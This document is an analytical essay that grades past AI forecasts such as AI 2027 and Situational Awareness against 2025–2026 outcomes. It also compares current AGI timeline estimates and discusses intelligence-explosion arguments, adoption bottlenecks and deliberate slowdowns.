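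Forecasters who extended the trend to ordinary work, however, overestimated progress. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of the tasks that agents complete inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. A trend that predicts test results well can therefore be a poor guide to how AI performs at work.

### Three detailed scenarios

In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author later worked with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral judge, but several details support his verdict. Kokotajlo expected companies to turn large language models into chatbots and the public to become very excited about them. He put the largest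 training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 operations, close to the best estimates for that year. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less clearly.

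Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is best known for claiming that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, but its forecasts of cluster size, investment and revenue are easier to grade. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents and draw about 1 GW. By Epoch AI's count, Colossus 2 had 1.5 million in November 2026, and the largest sites draw about 1 GW. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, roughly half of what Epoch AI now estimates. He was a little early on revenue. He thought a single large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026, while Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate in July.

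*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Most of the scenario is still in the future, but its first year and a half can be checked against events.

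| Item in *AI 2027* | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
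| Delay of the best Chinese models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| China starts to merge its AI projects into one | mid-2026 | no sign of it |
| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers, mid-2026 | yes | no |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the forecast pace. This figure averages over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and compute. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The grade for coding time horizons also depended on the comparison, because the chart published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the chart but 104% of the pace in the team's underlying model.

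A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then the team had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these was the SWE-Bench forecast, where AI had made only a fifth of the predicted gain. Part of the increase in the estimate may therefore come from dropping these predictions.

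Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside review, similarly credits the scenario's story with foreseeing that agents would do well in research and programming but struggle with consumers. OpenAI's and Perplexity's web browsers with built-in agents have had trouble attracting users, and a trial of buying Walmart's goods inside ChatGPT had disappointing results.

The end of 2026 will be a harder test. At the scenario's speed, the team's model puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. Mythos Preview was at 3.1 hours in April, so the horizon would have to double every six or seven weeks. According to Naam, Todd estimates from Anthropic's capability index that the best available models are at 30 to 40 hours. In the scenario, the stock market also rises 30% in 2026 and 10,000 people attend a protest against AI in Washington.

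### 100 million H100-equivalents

The hardware forecast in *AI 2027* has held up best. The compute supplement predicted a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 52 million at the end of 2026, 100 million around September 2027 and about 135 million at the end of that year.

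The forecast was less accurate about spending. The supplement expected spending on AI data centres to be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of AI capital spending for 2026 is close to $1 trillion. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but companies seem to be paying more for each unit of compute than the supplement assumed.

### Company leaders and sceptics

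In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*. No such system existed by the end of 2025. By January 2026 Musk had postponed that date by one to two years. He had also moved his date for AI to exceed all humans together from about 2029 to either 2030 or 2031.

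Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for the software industry, but Observer reports that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI was writing close to 100% of the company's code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Amodei's prediction as missed, along with Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd is more lenient, arguing that someone who read "six months" from a company leader as six to 18 months would have done quite well.

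Sceptics who expected a plateau have a worse record on capabilities. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Minerva's result on MATH came less than four months later, and GPT-4 just over a year later. In July 2025, according to Todd, Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics. Fourteen months later, OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium problem.

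The sceptics were partly right about how AI would improve, since recent gains have come more from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning than from larger initial training runs. They were also right that AI would not quickly transform the economy. Todd, who expected capabilities to improve very fast, agreed on this point and finds no large effect on output or employment so far.

### How the dates for AGI have moved

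Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but we can see how forecasters have revised them. Each row of the table uses its own definition, so the table is useful for comparing changes in the forecasts, not their levels.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, AI as transformative as the industrial revolution | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2040 (in 2022) |
| AI researchers, machines better at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
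| AI researchers, full automation of labour | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 2062 (in 2020) | 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, AI that can replace a laboratory's programmers | late 2029 (end of 2025) | mid-2028 (spring 2026) |

The latest Metaculus figure is from Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), and Kokotajlo's is from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The researchers' date for machines that outperform humans at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier within one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

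Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to name an earlier date next year, they should name it now. A long series of changes in one direction therefore suggests that they were slow to react, although it could also mean that events kept surprising them. Some revisions have gone the other way. The AI Futures team moved its dates later during 2025, when measured progress fell behind the scenario, and then earlier again in 2026.

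### Which way do the errors run?

A common summary is that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate effects on the real world. Open Philanthropy found this pattern in an earlier forecasting tournament. Benchmark progress exceeded the forecasts, while compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators fell short of them. Open Philanthropy's reviewer doubted that all of these were good measures of AI progress, since the compute questions were mostly about supercomputers used for other work.

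More recent results don't fit the summary well. Forecasters overestimated SWE-Bench scores, and their estimates for RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025 were almost exact. Revenue is a real-world effect, and people have underestimated it every year. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed it about half a year earlier. Most of the panel also expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

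Revenue can grow rapidly while the effect on the economy stays small, because $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. Forecasters most clearly overestimated how many Americans would worry about technology, how soon China would merge its laboratories, and how readily consumers would let an agent shop for them. These responses depend on politics and habit, for which forecasters have no steady trend to extend.

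The graded forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the four surprises in mathematics largely share a cause. Much of the recent progress on MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems came from one advance, training models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers.

The choice of forecasts matters just as much. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. Todd looked mostly at panel forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The loudest predictions attract attention because they are extreme, so many of them will fail. Benchmark forecasts tend to underestimate progress, because researchers build new benchmarks around tasks that AI cannot yet do but might soon learn.

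## What do forecasters expect of the next ten years, and why do they disagree?

Most forecasters who name a date for human-level AI put it between the early 2030s and the 2050s. Their dates differ partly because they define human-level AI differently. They also disagree about how quickly AI will improve, how much it would speed up research and the economy, and whether governments or companies will hold it back.

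### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system could cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

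The 2050 date is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the chance of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median date of 2047.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median researcher in the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s. The median for 2047 was 50%. But the researchers gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These answers are inconsistent, because "every task" includes AI research.

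On the forecasting platform Metaculus, about 1,800 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). In late October 2025 their median was June 2033, with a 25% chance by October 2028 and 75% by June 2045. A copy of the question stored by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows a median of September 2032.

The forecasting group Samotsvety last published a full forecast in January 2023. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and the human contestants, who are in the top 5%, can consult experts. The group gave this a 28% chance by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. The forecast is older than GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of what the group's members think now.

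The AI Futures Project expects faster progress. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In summer 2026, one of the project's three forecasters gave a 60% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. In April, the project reported median estimates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the other two forecasters.

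| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better or more cheaply | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | AI passes four tests, including one of robotics | 25% by late 2028, 50% by mid-2033, 75% by mid-2045 |
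| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a very hard Turing test | 28% by 2030 |
| One AI Futures forecaster | summer 2026 | Automated coder, if nobody slows AI down | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

LEAP also asks how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it would compare with the rise of humans, leaving 30% for anything less. Together, the last two figures for large effects, 24% and 11%, give a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, yet experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. One reason for the difference is that the first figure is an average, which a minority with very high expectations can pull up, while the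 second comes from medians.

In late 2025, the panel's experts estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress at the end of 2030. Their average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical work by 2030. The 23% is the panel's best-known number, and it is easy to misread as the probability of that scenario. A panelist who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would.

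A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so people who expected a plateau had no suitable option. The institute asked about the rapid scenario again in spring 2026, but its published highlights contain no new figure.

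### How much do definitions explain?

Metaculus has a second question, about "weakly general" AI, which requires no robotics. Longterm Wiki's copy from April 2026 shows a median of April 2028, almost four and a half years earlier than the median for general AI. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, so most of this gap comes from the definitions. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the medians for "every task" and "all labour" were 69 years apart.

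80,000 Hours argues that Metaculus's definition of general AI is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, and too loose because it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. A system might therefore pass all four of Metaculus's tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can also have different targets: what AI could do, when organisations will use it, or when society will change. But they add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

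Nine months of AI news did not bring the panelists much closer together. The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's future importance at the start and end of that period. Their average rating rose slightly, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level on the scale and 11% lowered it by more than one.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares when well-known forecasters expect roughly the same milestone, the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, several forecasters moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

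### Extrapolating the help that programmers get

Part of the real disagreement is about how to extend the present trend. The AI Futures Project now relies mainly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version of its model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so the time left until the automated coder is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

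Here u₀ is today's uplift, u_AC is the uplift at which an AI would count as an automated coder, and d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for u₀, 20 for u_AC and five months for d. With these numbers, t is 21 months, which puts the date at about spring 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in spring 2026, but METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that METR thinks underestimates the effect. If the uplift is 1.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the wait is 33 months instead of 21. If it is 4 and doubles every three and a half months, the wait is nine months.

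The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies and METR's time horizon, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes some reassurance from this, but the methods are not fully independent because the same people chose the inputs for each. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

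This forecast will be easy to test. Kokotajlo's numbers imply an uplift of about 12 by the end of 2027. If a controlled trial inside a leading laboratory found an uplift close to that, dates in the 2050s would be hard to defend. An uplift still around 2 would be strong evidence against an automated coder in 2028. The trial would have to measure finished work, because engineers' own estimates of the speed-up are unreliable.

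The LEAP panel may have been too cautious on a related question. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In April, Mythos Preview could already complete 3.1-hour tasks with the same reliability. At the recent doubling time in METR's data, a little over four months, the best model would reach eight hours by about October 2026.

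Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is a reason to move the LEAP dates somewhat earlier, but not to adopt the leaders' dates for AGI. Much of the recent surprise came from tests that a computer can mark, but LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation, including those where nobody can check the work quickly.

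### A century of progress in ten years

Even forecasters who agree on a date for AGI may disagree about what would happen next. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, with the first atomic bomb falling three months after the Manhattan Project begins and the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. If technology sped up but people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

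MacAskill and Moorhouse's model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold in ten years, or nearly double every year, to produce a century's worth of progress.

The equation for the software feedback loop, applied to technology as a whole, gives a similar result. If R is research effort and the exponent a describes how much extra effort helps, progress from a given starting point depends on the sum of R^a over time. A fast decade must therefore produce the same sum as an ordinary century, in which effort grows 4% a year:

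$$\frac{e^{10ar}-1}{r} = \frac{e^{100an}-1}{n}$$

Here n is the usual growth rate, about 0.039, and r is the rate needed during the fast decade. The other exponent, b, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, drops out because the fast decade and the ordinary century produce the same amount of progress.

If doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress (a = 1), effort has to grow about 850-fold, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure. If doubling the pace takes four times the effort (a = 0.5), effort has to grow about 25,000-fold. The required growth therefore depends heavily on how well millions of AI researchers could divide up the work, and nobody has yet observed such a workforce.

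AI might meet even the higher requirement. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which in their model would bring over 300 years of progress. If running costs fall only with the square root of effective training compute, research effort grows 100,000-fold, still four times the growth needed with a = 0.5.

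That fast decade begins only when AI's total research effort equals that of all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will probably happen within two decades and could happen well within one. If it happened in 2034, most of the century's worth of progress would come after 2036, so their argument could be correct even if the next ten years bring much less than that.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

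The main objection is that research needs more than thought. Somebody has to grow cells, build prototypes and wait to see whether patients recover. If AI supplies unlimited thinking but the number of laboratories stays the same, each extra AI researcher will add less than the one before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress and raise their requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They give several reasons why the delay would not be greater. Technological progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could raise it even if medicine made none. With so much thinking available, researchers could plan each experiment extremely carefully, learn more from old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to run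 them.

The point about averages is the weakest part of this reply. Suppose half of all research can only double its speed. For the average to be ten times as fast, the other half must become 18 times as fast. This may be possible, but a century of progress in mathematics and software does not make up for slow progress in medicine for people who want longer lives. The reply also depends on which allowance for experiments is right. If a is 0.5 and scarce experiments raise the requirement another tenfold, research effort must grow 250,000-fold, which is more than the 100,000-fold growth in the most cautious case.

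A stronger argument is that AI could help researchers choose better experiments, since many of the ones they run now are wasted. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If AI could choose candidates so well that three in ten succeeded, three times as many drugs would reach patients without hospitals having to test more. Progress would be faster, even though each trial would still take years.

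Most LEAP experts expect a much smaller effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their growth forecasts for a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030. The median forecast in that scenario is that advanced economies would grow 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. These economies have grown about 2% a year over the past two decades. At 2% a year, an economy becomes about seven times as large in a century. Growing that much in ten years would take about 22% a year.

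The experts' forecast for health is similarly modest. They expect American life expectancy to rise from 79 to 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. It rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, so a rise of 16 years over the next 77 would be only about a quarter faster. If medicine advanced by a century in ten years, we would expect a similar rise within that decade.

The experts may not have thought through how an economy would change if machines were better than the best people at both mental and physical work. Or they may expect such machines to be held back by shortages, laws and habits that a model of research leaves out. Drug trials could provide evidence before 2030 on whether extra thinking can replace some experiments. It can if drugs designed with AI pass mid-stage trials two or three times as often as other drugs. If they fail about as often, even with many more candidates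 available, the bottleneck is as serious as the critics believe.

### Will people and institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is best understood as a "normal technology". In their view, AI can be important and keep improving, but inventing a capability is only the first stage. Others then have to build products that use it, and people and organisations have to change how they work before those products are useful. These later stages take time even when the invention comes quickly. Before a hospital hands over decisions to a new system that did well on a test, it has to find out how the system fails, decide who is responsible and retrain its staff.

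Genewein and colleagues describe the normal-technology view as a real alternative to their own projections. On this view, AGI would have profound effects, but no greater than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt.

Someone can hold this view and still expect AI's abilities to grow quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts ability and use separately. It gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Once AI is capable enough, it gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. By these estimates, AI that capable could exist in 2036 while most office workers still have their jobs.

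He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He thinks AI has so far spread faster than the computer did in nearly every way. Unlike earlier technologies, a very capable AI could also help companies adopt it, for example by connecting itself to their old databases and training their staff. But it could not shorten court cases over who is liable for its mistakes.

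One reason to expect slow adoption is that somebody has to read and judge the results of open-ended work, and the number of people who can do so grows slowly. A company can safely automate work without this review only when a computer can check the result.

Falling costs favour fast adoption. Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could pay a few dollars for an AI run like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, or to have a 500,000-line program translated into another programming language in under two weeks.

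The economic record so far offers some support to both sides. AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work have grown faster than forecasters expected. But people still did over 94% of their tasks without AI at the end of 2025, and AI has still had no large effect on output or employment.

Some benefits do not appear in economic output, because people pay much less for a chatbot than it is worth to them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much the average American user would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The median expert's answer for 2026 was about $450, or $5,400 a year. In experiments in 2019, people wanted about $17,530 to give up search engines for a year and $8,414 to give up email. The studies used different methods, but by this measure AI chatbots are now worth less to their users than email was. If progress is rapid, the experts expect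 the figure to reach about $18,000 a year in 2030, roughly the same as for search engines.

That comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it covers only people who use chatbots and leaves out the value of an AI that designs a drug or runs a factory. A better test is output per hour of work, which has grown about 2% a year in the United States over the long run. If it grew more than 4% a year for two or three years before 2030, in industries that do not make AI or build data centres, AI would be changing the economy faster than computers or electricity did. If AI passes ever harder tests while productivity growth outside the technology industry stays near 2%, the speed at which institutions adopt AI is determining how fast it changes the economy.

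### Obstacles that growth could meet

Genewein and colleagues discuss some obstacles that would slow the progress of AI itself, such as a shortage of training data, the limits of current methods or diminishing returns to more compute. Other obstacles would limit the use of AI. More advanced systems may need so much more compute that better algorithms cannot make up the difference. This is most likely in contests such as cybersecurity. A company cannot defend itself with last year's cheap model if attackers have this year's best one, so both sides will spend more as AI improves. Laboratories may also use much of the new compute for research instead of serving customers. Some tasks may still need people, who would then hold up everything that depends on those tasks. Genewein and colleagues also list laws and the need for physical equipment as obstacles to using AI in the physical world.

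They do not estimate the size of any of these effects. They expect growth to slow eventually and follow an S-shaped curve, as it does in other finite systems, but they do not know when it will slow. They warn that the median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers because the uncertainty is so large.

Companies could soon help to separate some of these obstacles by publishing data they already have on what share of paid AI work runs on their newest models. If most of that work moves to models at least a year old, falling prices will matter a great deal and cheap AI will spread quickly. If customers keep paying for the best available model, the enormous headcounts based on cheap models will be a poor guide to the economy.

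A slowdown in hardware growth would be another test. Astral Codex Ten predicts a global compute shortage in about 2028, which could slow progress if better algorithms depend on more compute each year. If models kept improving at the old rate for a year or two after hardware growth slowed, that would support forecasters who expect software advances to sustain progress on their own. If model improvement slowed at the same time as hardware growth, these forecasters' shortest timelines would have much less support.

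### Choosing to slow down

Several of the fastest forecasts assume that nobody tries to slow AI development. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade if companies keep scaling AI up without a collective agreement to slow down. The AI Futures Project now says its dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible. It had not made this clear before, and some of its forecasters had ignored the possibility of government intervention.

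Such a forecast can't be compared directly with one that allows for political intervention. Suppose someone accepts the 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if nobody slows AI down, but sees a one-in-four chance that a deliberate slowdown would delay it beyond that date. The overall probability is then 45%. The LEAP and Metaculus questions include no such condition, so some of their later dates may come from people who expect governments to act rather than AI to hit a technical barrier.

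In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel gives a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Panelists who expected a later date argued that companies hold back dangerous models voluntarily and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology instead of whether it is published.

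Two days after the survey closed, on 12 June 2026, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not meet the definition, because the models were already public. The order shows that a government can act within days, but restricting a model does not necessarily slow AI development, because a company that can't sell its new model can still use it to build the next one. Restrictions on release might therefore delay AI's economic effects while research inside the laboratories continues at almost full speed.

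A serious accident could make stronger measures more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts think it is as likely to come by 2035 as later, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035. Some panelists expect such warnings to lead to protective laws before anything much worse happens.

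Competition discourages AI companies from slowing down. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a take-off scenario in which developers neglect safety because they are racing each other, and the economy grows substantially while many people lose their jobs. A company that slows down alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up, so leaders who want to go slower, as Anthropic's Amodei says he does, need the others to agree.

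Public statements in favour of a slowdown are therefore weak evidence that one will happen. It would be much better evidence if a leading company had the chips and money for its next model but postponed it because of an agreed limit, such as one based on prediction error, and outsiders checked that its competitors were doing the same. If that happens before 2030, forecasts that assume maximum speed will no longer apply. If companies keep breaking their own records after one or two serious accidents, forecasters will have little reason to add years for deliberate restraint.
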